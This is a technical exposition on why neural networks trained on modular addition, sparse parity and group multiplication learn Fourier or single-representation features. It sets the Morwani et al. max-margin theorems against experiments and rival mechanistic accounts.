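The output layer applies the same kind of identity again to compare the sum with each candidate $c$, and adds the results across frequencies.

Five cosines of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions for these five frequencies from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing (about 4.73). When they instead removed everything else from the scores, the loss fell by 70%.

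A single frequency would give the right answers, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, close to the right answer's 1, because $14\times 8=112$ is almost a full turn. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the right answer.

### The same method in a two-layer network

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that carry out this method in a much simpler network. It has one hidden layer and no biases, and each hidden unit squares its input. A hidden unit has one weight $u(a)$ for each possible first number, one weight $v(b)$ for each possible second number, and one weight $w(c)$ for its effect on the score of each answer. It adds the following to the score of $c$:

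$$(u(a)+v(b))^2\,w(c)=u(a)^2w(c)+v(b)^2w(c)+2u(a)v(b)w(c).$$

The last term supplies the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. Gromov made $u$, $v$ and $w$ cosines of the same frequency with phases (horizontal shifts) $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$. If $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, the phases cancel in one part of the product, which is then proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. The unwanted parts all keep a phase, so if the phases are random, these parts largely cancel when the network sums over many hidden units. The construction therefore becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Weights that follow a cosine of one frequency are called Fourier features.

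Other weights solve the task just as well. For example, a lookup table can devote two hidden units to each pair $(a,b)$. They raise the score of the right answer for their own pair and cancel each other on every other input. This takes $2p^2$ hidden units and gets every pair right without using any of the structure of modular addition. The task alone therefore doesn't explain why trained networks use cosines.

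### The max-margin theorem

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues gave an explanation for networks with squared units in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They took all $p^2$ pairs as training data and asked which weights have the largest normalized margin. They measured the size of the weights with the $L_{2,3}$ norm. To compute it, one takes the Euclidean length $\|\omega_i\|$ of all the weights into and out of hidden unit $i$, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root:

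$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_i\|\omega_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Their Theorem 7 covers every prime $p>2$ and every such network with at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units. The largest possible normalized margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)},$$

and every network that attains it has two properties:

- Each active hidden unit uses a single frequency. Its weights $u$, $v$ and $w$ are cosines of that frequency with the same amplitude, and their phases satisfy $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$.
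- Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in at least one hidden unit.

Gromov had used the same phase condition. For $p=71$, the theorem requires 280 hidden units, and the largest normalized margin is about 0.00046. A lookup table with evenly balanced weights has a margin of $2/(3\sqrt3\,p^2)$, or about 0.000076. This is about a sixth of the maximum, although the lookup table and the maximum-margin network both classify every pair correctly.

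*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers. The matching norm becomes $L_{2,k+1}$, the sufficient width grows to $2^{2k-1}(p-1)/2$, and the max-margin network again uses every frequency.

### From the whole network to one hidden unit

A minimum over all pairs is hard to maximize directly, so the proof rewrites the margin on the table as an average. If $g(\theta,x)$ is the margin of network $\theta$ on pair $x$, the smallest margin equals the lowest average margin that any weighting $q$ of the pairs can produce:

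$$\gamma^*=\max_\theta\min_q\ \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\,[g(\theta,x)].$$

Suppose that a network $\theta^*$ has the largest possible average margin among networks of norm at most 1 under some weighting $q^*$ of the pairs, and that $q^*$ gives weight only to pairs on which the margin of $\theta^*$ is smallest. Then $\theta^*$ is a max-margin solution, because the smallest margin of any other such network is at most its average under $q^*$, which is at most the average of $\theta^*$, which equals the smallest margin of $\theta^*$. Morwani and colleagues call $(\theta^*,q^*)$ a certificate pair. All pairs play the same role in modular addition, so they guessed that $q^*$ weights them equally.

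A second difficulty is that the margin on each pair involves the highest score among the wrong answers, which depends on all the hidden units together. The proof replaces this score with the average score of the $p-1$ wrong answers. This gives the class-weighted margin, which is never smaller than the true margin and equals it when all the wrong answers tie. It is therefore enough to find a network that maximizes the average class-weighted margin and gives all wrong answers the same score.

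The average class-weighted margin is a sum over hidden units, so we can study each unit separately. Doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies both its contribution to the margin and its term in $\sum_i\|\omega_i\|^3$ by eight. The ratio of the two therefore depends only on the direction of the weights. When $\sum_i\|\omega_i\|^3$ is fixed, a network maximizes the average margin by using only the directions with the highest ratio, and it can divide the fixed total among them in any way.

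### Why each hidden unit has one frequency

The proof finds the best directions by breaking the weights down into waves with the discrete Fourier transform, $\hat u(j)=\sum_a u(a)e^{-2\pi i ja/p}$. The size of $\hat u(j)$ measures how much of frequency $j$ the weights $u$ contain.

The terms $u(a)^2w(c)$ and $v(b)^2w(c)$ contribute nothing on average. For a fixed $a$, each $c$ is the right answer for exactly one $b$, so the first term favours right answers no more than wrong ones, and the same goes for the second. In the product term, waves of different frequencies average to zero over the table. The average class-weighted margin of one hidden unit is then

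$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

Phases that meet Gromov's condition at each frequency make every term as large as its amplitudes allow. Write $A_j$, $B_j$ and $C_j$ for the amplitudes of $u$, $v$ and $w$ at frequency $j$, that is, the sizes of their Fourier transforms there. Combining each frequency $j$ with its mirror image $-j$ leaves

$$\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_j A_jB_jC_j,$$

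where $j$ runs from 1 to $(p-1)/2$. The limit on the unit's length is a limit on squares: over these frequencies, the sum of $A_j^2+B_j^2+C_j^2$ can be at most $p/2$. The objective is a sum of products of three amplitudes, so it rewards concentration.

If a hidden unit puts everything on one frequency and divides it evenly among $u$, $v$ and $w$, each squared amplitude is $p/6$. Its contribution is

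$$\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\left(\frac p6\right)^{3/2}=\gamma^*.$$

Now suppose that the unit spreads its weights evenly over $K$ frequencies. Each squared amplitude falls to $p/(6K)$, so each product shrinks by a factor of $K^{3/2}$. There are $K$ products, and the total is

$$K\cdot K^{-3/2}\gamma^*=\frac{\gamma^*}{\sqrt K}.$$

Splitting a unit's weight evenly across two frequencies reduces its contribution by 29%, and an even split across four reduces it by half. Uneven splits also reduce it, because the contribution is largest only when all the weight is on one frequency.

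The same calculation explains the poor margin of the lookup table. Each of its hidden units responds to one value of $a$ and one value of $b$, and a spike at a single value contains all frequencies equally. At $p=71$ there are 35 frequencies, so the factor is $1/\sqrt{35}$, or about 0.17.

### Why the network needs every frequency

So far, all frequencies are equally good. A network whose hidden units all used frequency 1 could reach the largest average class-weighted margin, but its wrong answers would not tie. The case $p=5$ is small enough to check by hand. It has only two frequencies, 1 and 2. For $a=2$ and $b=4$, the right answer is 1, and the cosines give these scores:

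| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 only | Frequency 2 only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.25 |

All three columns have the same total weight, measured by the $L_{2,3}$ norm. With either frequency alone, the right answer scores 1.81 higher than two of the wrong answers but only 0.69 higher than the other two. With half of each, it scores 1.25 higher than every wrong answer. The average lead over the wrong answers is 1.25 in every column, so the class-weighted margin is the same in all three. The true margin is the lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, so combining the frequencies equally raises it from 0.69 to 1.25. Any unequal mixture leaves two wrong answers less than 1.25 behind the right one.

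For larger $p$, the sum of the cosines over all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies is $(p-1)/2$ for the right answer and $-\tfrac12$ for every wrong one, so equal shares again produce a tie. Eight hidden units are enough to produce the cosine for one frequency exactly. The cosine of $a+b-c$ expands into four products, each with one factor for $a$, one for $b$ and one for $c$. Two squared units can produce each product, because

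$$(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2=4xy.$$

Eight units for each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies give $4(p-1)$ units, the width in the theorem. This network has the same margin on every input pair, so it and the equal weighting of input pairs form a certificate pair.

The certificate also implies that every other max-margin network must have margin $\gamma^*$ on every pair and against every wrong answer. Its scores must therefore be $\gamma^*$ for the right answer and zero for the rest, up to an amount added equally to all candidates. This pattern of scores contains every frequency, and each hidden unit contributes only one, so the network needs at least one unit for each frequency.

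### Training on all sums modulo 71

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units on all 5,041 pairs modulo 71 and compared them with the theorem. For each hidden unit, they measured how much of the power in its input weights belonged to its strongest frequency.

With squared units and a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty, this share ended at almost exactly 1 for all units, and the normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. In a ReLU network trained with an ordinary $L_2$ penalty, the shares clustered around 0.9, so the hidden units were close to single waves. Both networks used all 35 frequencies, each in roughly the same number of hidden units.

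The theorem of Wei and colleagues holds for any norm, including $L_{2,3}$, but it concerns only global minimizers, so the measured margin is important. In this experiment, gradient descent came close to the maximum with the help of an increasing learning rate. Morwani and colleagues doubled the rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, during the first 10,000 of 40,000 steps because the gradient shrinks exponentially late in training.

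The proof relies on expanding a square, so it does not cover ReLU units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. This shows that Fourier features are sufficient for ReLU networks, but not that they maximize the margin.

Trained ReLU networks nevertheless look much like the theorem's solution. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on the full table modulo 23, using AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay. Each hidden unit learned a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. Both numbers shared the same input weights, so the theorem's phase condition would make the output phase twice the input phase. The trained units satisfied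 this relation.

### The $L_{2,3}$ norm and ordinary weight decay

He and colleagues describe the $L_{2,3}$ penalty as non-standard. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which makes a substantial difference for a network with squared units. Suppose we replace a hidden unit with two identical copies that together produce the same output. Each copy needs about 79% of the original length, since $0.79^3\approx\tfrac12$. The sum of cubed lengths stays the same, but the sum of squared lengths rises by 26%. Ordinary weight decay therefore favours a few large hidden units over many small ones.

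This preference also makes the proof fail. Under the Euclidean norm, the largest average class-weighted margin is reached by putting the whole budget into one hidden unit. One unit cannot make all the wrong answers tie, so the equal weighting no longer yields a certificate pair. Morwani and colleagues chose the exponent 3 because it equals the network's degree of homogeneity, so the budget can be divided among hidden units without lowering the maximum average margin.

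A two-layer ReLU network has degree 2, so the corresponding norm is $L_{2,2}$, the ordinary Euclidean norm. Ordinary weight decay therefore penalizes one large ReLU unit and two smaller copies with the same combined output equally, as the $L_{2,3}$ penalty does for squared units. This may be why the ReLU networks modulo 71 and modulo 23 used every frequency.

Which solution is better depends on the norm, as a calculation for squared units modulo 113 shows. Suppose that the frequencies in use share the norm budget equally and that each has the same number of equally long hidden units. The table gives the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, in units of the right answer's score when one frequency has the whole budget. The five-frequency set is the one that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer.

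| Frequencies in use | Fixed $L_{2,3}$ norm | Fixed Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Five (14, 35, 41, 42, 52) | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

With the $L_{2,3}$ norm fixed, using all the frequencies gives about twice the margin of using five. With the Euclidean norm fixed, using five gives a margin about 60% larger than using all of them, because splitting the weights among $K$ frequencies divides the margin by an additional factor of $\sqrt K$. A single frequency gives a poor margin under both norms. The comparison covers only these three designs and does not identify the best network for the Euclidean norm, but it shows that the conclusion "every frequency occurs" depends on the norm.

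### Networks that use only a few frequencies

Trained transformers use only some of the available frequencies. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used 5 of 56, and four more runs from different random starting weights each used 3 or 4. When they varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data, the networks with weight decay that solved the task used 2 to 5. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, used 5 to 9.

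The first property in the theorem carries over better than the second. In 433 of the main transformer's 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

A few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) showed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They considered a network that adds up cosines of $m$ randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus $n$, so that the right answer gets a score of $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

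$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For modulus $n=113$, with four random frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than a tenth of its own score. The number of frequencies needed for such a lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Once the lead is positive, a network can lower its training loss by scaling up its weights, so it can fit the table well without maximizing the normalized margin.

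McCracken and colleagues also found that networks with one hidden layer learned about $n/2$ frequencies, as in the theorem, when they received each number directly as a symbol. Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable embedding that first converts each symbol into a list of numbers, reduced this to a handful. The researchers say they do not know why either change has this effect.

The calculation above suggests a possible reason. A trainable embedding adds a layer, which raises the degree of a ReLU network from 2 to 3, while weight decay still penalizes squared weights. Five frequencies had a larger margin than 56 under this kind of mismatch. This is only a conjecture, because all hidden units share the embedding, so the penalty no longer splits into a separate term for each unit as it does in the calculation.

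The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an experiment modulo 31, where 15 frequencies are available. Networks trained with Adam needed an average of 6.7 input frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy, and networks trained with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3. A theorem about one fixed norm cannot explain such differences.

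### What the theorem leaves open about grokking

The theorem assumes training on the whole addition table, which leaves no pairs for testing. It explains why a large margin favours Fourier features over a lookup table, but both are correct on all the data, and the theorem does not show that a larger margin improves accuracy on new pairs. If some pairs were missing from training, a Fourier solution would still give the right sums for them, whereas a lookup table would have no entries. But training on a random selection of pairs destroys the symmetry behind the equal weighting, so the proof no longer applies. The theorem also does not determine how much of the table a network needs to generalize.

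The theorem also describes only an endpoint of training. It does not establish when training reaches that endpoint or that training first passes through a solution that generalizes badly. Of the three claims in the margin explanation, it supports only part of the third, by identifying which features a large margin requires.

Fourier features also appear under squared error, which does not reward an ever larger margin. Gromov trained a network with squared units on this loss by plain gradient descent, using 49% of the table and no regularization. The network grokked, and its weights became approximately periodic, with phases that nearly satisfied $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$.

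Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, show why waves suit this objective too. They consider a closely related network whose hidden units multiply their two inputs instead of squaring the sum. If $\hat x_l$ and $\hat y_l$ are the Fourier transforms of the two inputs at frequency $l$, the correct output at that frequency is

$$\sqrt p\,\hat x_l\,\hat y_l.$$

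In the Fourier basis, modular addition splits into separate multiplications, one for each frequency, so a hidden unit with a single frequency can contribute to one without affecting the others. Yarotsky and colleagues point out that Gromov gives experimental evidence, but no proof, that training converges to the cosine weights.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also derives single-frequency units, but from the training of individual hidden units. In a network with squared units, gradient ascent on a utility function for one unit, with its norm held fixed, leads to a single frequency from almost all starting weights.

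Finding Fourier features in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that margin maximization produced them. The experiment modulo 71 with squared units is stronger evidence, because the network's normalized margin approached the value the theorem predicts.

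## Sparse parity and group multiplication: the same argument on other tasks

The certificate-pair method behind the modular addition theorem also works for other tasks with enough symmetry. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* applies it to sparse parity, where a network must pick out a few relevant inputs, and to group multiplication, which extends modular addition to operations such as composing permutations. In both cases the network again trains on every possible input.

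### Sparse parity

An input to the sparse parity task is a list of $n$ signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network is not told which $k$ signs matter. Even $k-1$ of the relevant signs together give no information about the label, whereas in the majority vote that Lyu and colleagues used, each relevant sign agreed with the label three times out of four.

Theorem 8 of Morwani and colleagues covers two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to the power $k$. A hidden unit with input weights $u$ and a pair of output weights $w$, one for each label, adds $(u\cdot x)^k w$ to the scores. The network has degree $k+1$, so the matching norm is $L_{2,k+1}$. With at least $2^{k-1}$ hidden units, the largest normalized margin is

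$$\gamma^*=k!\sqrt{2(k+1)^{-(k+1)}}.$$

In every network that attains the maximum margin, each active hidden unit has nonzero input weights only on the $k$ relevant inputs. These $k$ weights all have the same absolute value, which equals the length of $w$.

The reason is similar to the one for single frequencies. Expanding $(u\cdot x)^k$ gives many products of inputs, but only the product of the $k$ relevant ones correlates with the label. Its coefficient is $k!$ times the product of the $k$ relevant weights. Weight on any other input uses up the norm without raising the average margin. The average margin depends on the product of the $k$ relevant input weights and the output weight, and for a fixed sum of squares, this product is largest when all $k+1$ weights are equal in size. With $n=10$ and $k=4$, a hidden unit that spread its input weights evenly over all ten inputs would contribute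 16% as much as one that spread the same input norm evenly over the four relevant inputs.

A single unit also produces unwanted products, which cancel when the network combines units with different sign patterns. For $k=2$, two units are enough, as they are for the products in modular addition.

For $k=4$ the formula gives $24\sqrt{2/3125}$, or about 0.61. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units on the case $n=10$, $k=4$, using gradient descent and a small $L_{2,5}$ penalty. Over 30,000 steps its normalized margin approached the predicted maximum, and the largest hidden units had the predicted weights.

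### Groups and representations

A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo. The group $S_3$ consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects: one that leaves them in place, three swaps and two cyclic shifts. The task is to predict the product $ab$ from $a$ and $b$. For permutations, $ab$ and $ba$ can differ. Modular addition is the special case in which the operations are rotations of a circle.

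A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. $S_3$ has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every element.
- The sign representation assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the other elements.
- The third assigns 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, with the three objects as its corners.

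These matrices have $1+1+4=6$ entries in total, which equals the number of elements in the group. The two numbers are also equal for every other finite group with real representations of the kind considered here. Each entry takes a value at every group element, and these values form a list. Any pattern of weights over the group is a linear combination of these lists, just as any pattern over the numbers 0 to $p-1$ is a linear combination of waves.

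A network can score a candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $R(a)R(b)R(c)^{-1}$. This trace is called the character of $abc^{-1}$, written $\chi_R(abc^{-1})$. It is largest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the triangle representation, the character is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a cyclic shift. The sign representation cannot solve the task alone, because it gives the same score to every candidate with the same parity (even or odd) as the right answer.

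### Each hidden unit uses one representation

Theorem 9 covers networks with squared units and groups with real irreducible representations. Write $|G|$ for the number of elements and $d_R$ for the dimension of representation $R$. If the network has at least $2\sum_R d_R^3$ hidden units and the characters meet a condition explained below, the largest normalized margin under the $L_{2,3}$ norm is

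$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}\,\sum_R d_R^{5/2}},$$

where the sums leave out the trivial representation. In every network that attains this margin, each active hidden unit uses a single representation, and every nontrivial representation occurs in at least one unit.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks on three permutation groups. The predicted margins in the table follow from the formula.

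| Group | Elements | Hidden units required | Hidden units in the run | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3$ | 6 | 18 | 30 | 0.024 |
| $S_4$ | 24 | 126 | 200 | 0.0021 |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 0.00013 |

In all three runs the normalized margin approached the predicted value, and each hidden unit ended up using one representation. More units used the higher-dimensional representations. As with modular addition, the training schedule helped. For $S_3$ and $S_4$, Morwani and colleagues doubled the learning rate fifteen times, from 0.05 to about 1,638.

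### The condition on characters

The proof for modular addition could treat all wrong answers alike, but this doesn't work for permutations. If all wrong answers in $S_3$ count equally, a hidden unit that uses the sign representation has an average margin of 1.2, on a suitable scale, compared with 0.85 for one that uses the triangle representation. The best network would then consist entirely of sign units, which cannot solve the task.

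The proof therefore gives more weight to the wrong answers that the sign representation cannot rule out. In $S_3$, a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a cyclic shift gets a weight of 0.27, and one that differs by a swap gets 0.15. Both kinds of unit then have an average margin of 0.90. Weights cannot be negative, and this is the source of the condition: for every type of element $C$ other than the identity,

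$$\sum_R d_R^{3/2}\chi_R(C)<0.$$

The condition holds for the permutation groups up to $S_5$, but only narrowly in $S_5$, where the sum for permutations that cycle all five objects is −0.30. In $S_6$, the sum for cycles of five objects is +11, so the theorem does not apply.

When the condition fails, Morwani and colleagues look for a subset of representations and an equally large subset of element types for which the argument still works. They solve two sets of linear equations and check that the solutions satisfy several inequalities. If the inequalities hold, each hidden unit still uses one representation, but only the chosen representations appear in the max-margin network. The wrong answers no longer all have the same score, because those outside the chosen types can score lower.

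### Trained networks use fewer representations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had already examined ReLU networks that grok group multiplication. In their main network for $S_5$, 119 of the 128 hidden units used the standard representation, which assigns a 4×4 matrix to each permutation. Another 7 used the sign representation, and 2 were inactive. This fits the theorem's first property, even though the theorem's assumptions don't cover ReLU units.

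The second property fails, as it did for transformers trained on modular addition. Theorem 9 predicts that networks learn all six nontrivial representations of $S_5$. Over 50 random seeds, the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained most often learned two, usually sign and standard, and never learned the six-dimensional one.

The margin does not explain this choice well. Multiplying each matrix of the standard representation by the permutation's sign gives a second four-dimensional representation. The construction in Theorem 9 gives the following margins for networks of squared units that use only some of the representations, in the best proportions.

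| Representations in use | Share of the largest $L_{2,3}$ margin |
|---|---|
| Standard | 55% |
| Standard and sign | 78% |
| Standard times sign | 83% |
| All six | 100% |

Adding the sign representation helps because the standard one is worst at distinguishing the right answer from wrong answers that differ from it by a single swap. But "standard times sign" alone does better than this pair. Chughtai and colleagues likewise noted that "standard times sign" performs better than the standard representation for a given weight norm in their networks, though the networks tended to learn the standard one.

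Experiments in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) suggest that the starting weights influence which representation the network learns. All twenty ordinary runs on $S_5$ ended mainly on the same one of the two four-dimensional representations. At the start, each of the two accounts for about 13% of the embedding's squared length. Raising the other one's starting share to 18% made all ten test runs end mainly on that one instead.

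A network can also generalize to the whole table with one representation, so it doesn't need the max-margin solution, which uses all of them. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embedding to a single four-dimensional representation, the median time to reach 95% test accuracy fell from 64,050 steps to 150.

### The dispute over the algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks store the matrices $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, multiply them in the hidden layer and then compute the character for each candidate. They recovered the product matrices from the hidden layer, and when they removed the directions for the standard product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

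Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and reached a different conclusion. On their account, a hidden unit checks a simple fact about the product, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place, and the second moves some place to place 5. The product passes the check exactly when these two places are the same. For $S_5$, the unit assigns each permutation one of five numbers according to its place, chosen so that the two numbers cancel when the places match. Twenty-five such checks identify any permutation of five objects.

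The permutations that receive the same number form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside $S_5$. Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of hidden units varied less within the cosets of one of these smaller groups than overall. They also replaced the ReLU units with absolute values, which make it clearer whether two numbers cancel. The loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, a drop that the matrix account does not predict. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the one-by-one sign matrices, and showed that counting shared cosets also produces scores that correlate with characters.

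The two accounts describe different aspects of the same units. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the weights involve a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation of $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Such weights belong to one representation and are also constant on cosets.

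Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. The coset explanation alone guaranteed 0% for every network, though this may partly reflect how they translated it into a program. Many of the networks that their explanation failed to cover had visibly different weights. One group of these had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests training had stopped at a poorer solution.

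Their account also explains why the standard representation is more common than its product with the sign. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first and ten for the second, so a complete ReLU circuit needs 25 hidden units for the first and 100 for the second. A theorem about squared units does not capture this difference in circuit size.

### What the margin can decide

The proof of Theorem 9 says more about hidden units than the theorem does. The inequalities in the proof become equalities only if a unit's weights have the form

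$$u(a)=r^\top R(a)s,\qquad v(b)=s^\top R(b)t,\qquad w(c)=r^\top R(c)t$$

for some vectors $r$, $s$ and $t$, up to scale and sign. Wu and colleagues found weights of this form in trained ReLU networks. In their circuits, $r$ and $t$ come from the finite set of vectors, which makes the weights constant on cosets. The margin theorem leaves the three vectors free. A wide enough network of squared units can reach exactly the same maximum margin with coset units or with units that have no coset structure, so the theorem cannot settle the dispute. It does, however, explain how the input and output weights of a unit fit together.

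The margin does distinguish these solutions from some more economical ones. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, attribute generalization to solutions that need few multiplications. The construction in Theorem 9 multiplies 2×2 matrices in the usual way, with eight products of entries. Strassen's method needs only seven, but one of them is

$$(A_{11}+A_{22})(B_{11}+B_{22}),$$

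which does not have the max-margin form. In networks whose hidden units multiply their two inputs, Shutman and colleagues found that training often reached the smallest possible number of products, in the low dimensions where they could check it. These solutions are correct but do not maximize the margin.

Shutman and colleagues used squared error, mostly with plain gradient descent and no regularization, and each hidden unit still converged to a single representation. Such units are therefore weak evidence of margin maximization, just as Fourier features are.

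### Late generalization proved without a margin argument

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* that two-layer ReLU networks can fit their training data first and generalize later. The task resembles the one that Wei and colleagues used to separate kernel predictors from networks that learn features. Points with one label cluster around $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$, and points with the other label cluster around $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular. Opposite clusters share a label, so no linear classifier can do well on new points. A small constant fraction of the $n$ training labels is wrong.

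Gradient descent trains only the first layer, without weight decay. With high probability, after one step the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but its accuracy on new points is close to 50%. From about step $Cn^{0.01}$ to step $\sqrt n$, where $C$ is a large constant, it still fits every training label but also classifies almost all new points correctly.

The proof follows individual hidden units through training. After one step, the network as a whole is close to a linear classifier. It can fit even the wrong labels because in such high dimensions the points are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the network can adjust its output on each point almost separately. Later steps gradually turn the hidden units towards the four cluster centers, which lets the network generalize.

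The proof also needs all training examples to contribute nearly equally to the gradient, so that the wrong labels do not gain too much influence. The margin theorems instead rely on the examples with the smallest margins coming to dominate the gradient. The step size in the XOR theorem is so small that the scores stay near zero up to step $\sqrt n$, and the average loss stays near $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Lyu and Li's theorem on rising margins applies only after the average loss falls below $(\log 2)/n$, so the network learns features that generalize before that theorem applies.

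This route also differs from the switch that Lyu and colleagues analyzed, because the starting weights are tiny compared with the first step, whereas the kernel regime in their theorems requires large starting weights. The proved delay is also short. Even for a million examples, $n^{0.01}$ is only about 1.15, so the bound on the delay is little more than the constant $C$. The theorem gives no guarantee beyond step $\sqrt n$, so it does not show whether the network would still generalize if training continued until the margin converged.

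## Modular addition on part of the table: how much data each regime needs

The max-margin theorem for modular addition assumes that the network trains on all $p^2$ pairs, which leaves no new pairs to generalize to. Mohamadi and colleagues studied how many pairs the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of squared units, needs to generalize. During the phase of training when the network acts as a fixed kernel, it needs a constant fraction of the table to reach a low squared loss, however large $p$ is. If it fits its training pairs with a large enough margin, about $p^{5/3}$ pairs are enough, a fraction of the table that shrinks as $p$ grows. With a training set between these two sizes, a network can fit early and generalize late.

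### Scrambling the table makes no difference to training

The network's inputs and outputs are arbitrary symbols. If we rename the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers separately and at random, the new table shows no trace of addition, although only the names have changed.

If the starting weights are rearranged to match the renamed symbols, each step of gradient descent makes the same changes in different places, and the trained network gives the old answers under the new names. The starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, so the rearranged weights are as likely as the original ones. Averaged over the starting weights, training does equally well on the true table and on any scrambled one. This property is called permutation equivariance.

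Mohamadi and colleagues proved this property for gradient descent and sketched how to extend the proof to Adam. With small modifications, it also holds for transformers, which share their input weights between the two positions. The property comes from how a network receives the numbers and how its weights are initialized, which helps explain why such different architectures all fail early on this task.

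Equivariance hinders learning only when combined with a kernel that does not depend on the training data. A network that groks is equivariant throughout training and still learns.

### What a fixed kernel can learn

A kernel predictor computes its output for $x$ as a weighted sum of the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs,

$$\Psi(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\lambda_i.$$

With $p$ possible answers, each $\lambda_i$ is a list of $p$ numbers, so $n$ training pairs provide $np$ adjustable coefficients. A full set of predictions has $p^3$ scores, one for each pair and candidate answer. Whatever the coefficients, the predictions lie in a subspace with at most $np$ of the $p^3$ dimensions. The kernel and the training inputs determine this subspace, regardless of the labels.

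By equivariance, the expected loss on the true table equals the average loss over all scrambled tables. These tables point in so many different directions that no single subspace can come close to most of them. Apart from a small constant part, the subspace captures on average little more than its share of the dimensions, $np/p^3=n/p^2$. The proof of Theorem 4.3 in Mohamadi and colleagues makes this precise. Compared with a predictor that always outputs zero, the expected squared loss is at least

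$$1-\frac1p-\frac{n}{p^2}\,e^{2/(p-1)}.$$

For $p=97$ and training on 2,050 of the 9,409 pairs, this is 77%. The average is over the whole table, including the training pairs. If the predictor fits those exactly, all of the loss comes from the unseen pairs, where it must be at least 98% of the loss of always predicting zero. With half the table in the training set, the figure for the other half is still 96%. Measured by squared error, such a predictor learns almost nothing beyond the pairs it trained on.

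Mohamadi and colleagues also analyzed a regression form of the task, in which the network receives a triple $(a,b,c)$ and should output $p$ if $c$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 3.4 states that a fixed kernel needs to train on a constant fraction of all $p^3$ triples.

The same kernel can still fit the training set. For the regression form, Theorem 3.1 shows that about $n/p$ hidden units, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for the NTK of the starting weights to reach zero training loss on any consistent labels, right or wrong. With fewer than $n/(3p)$ units, it cannot fit some sets of labels, because each hidden unit adds at most $3p$ to the rank of the kernel matrix.

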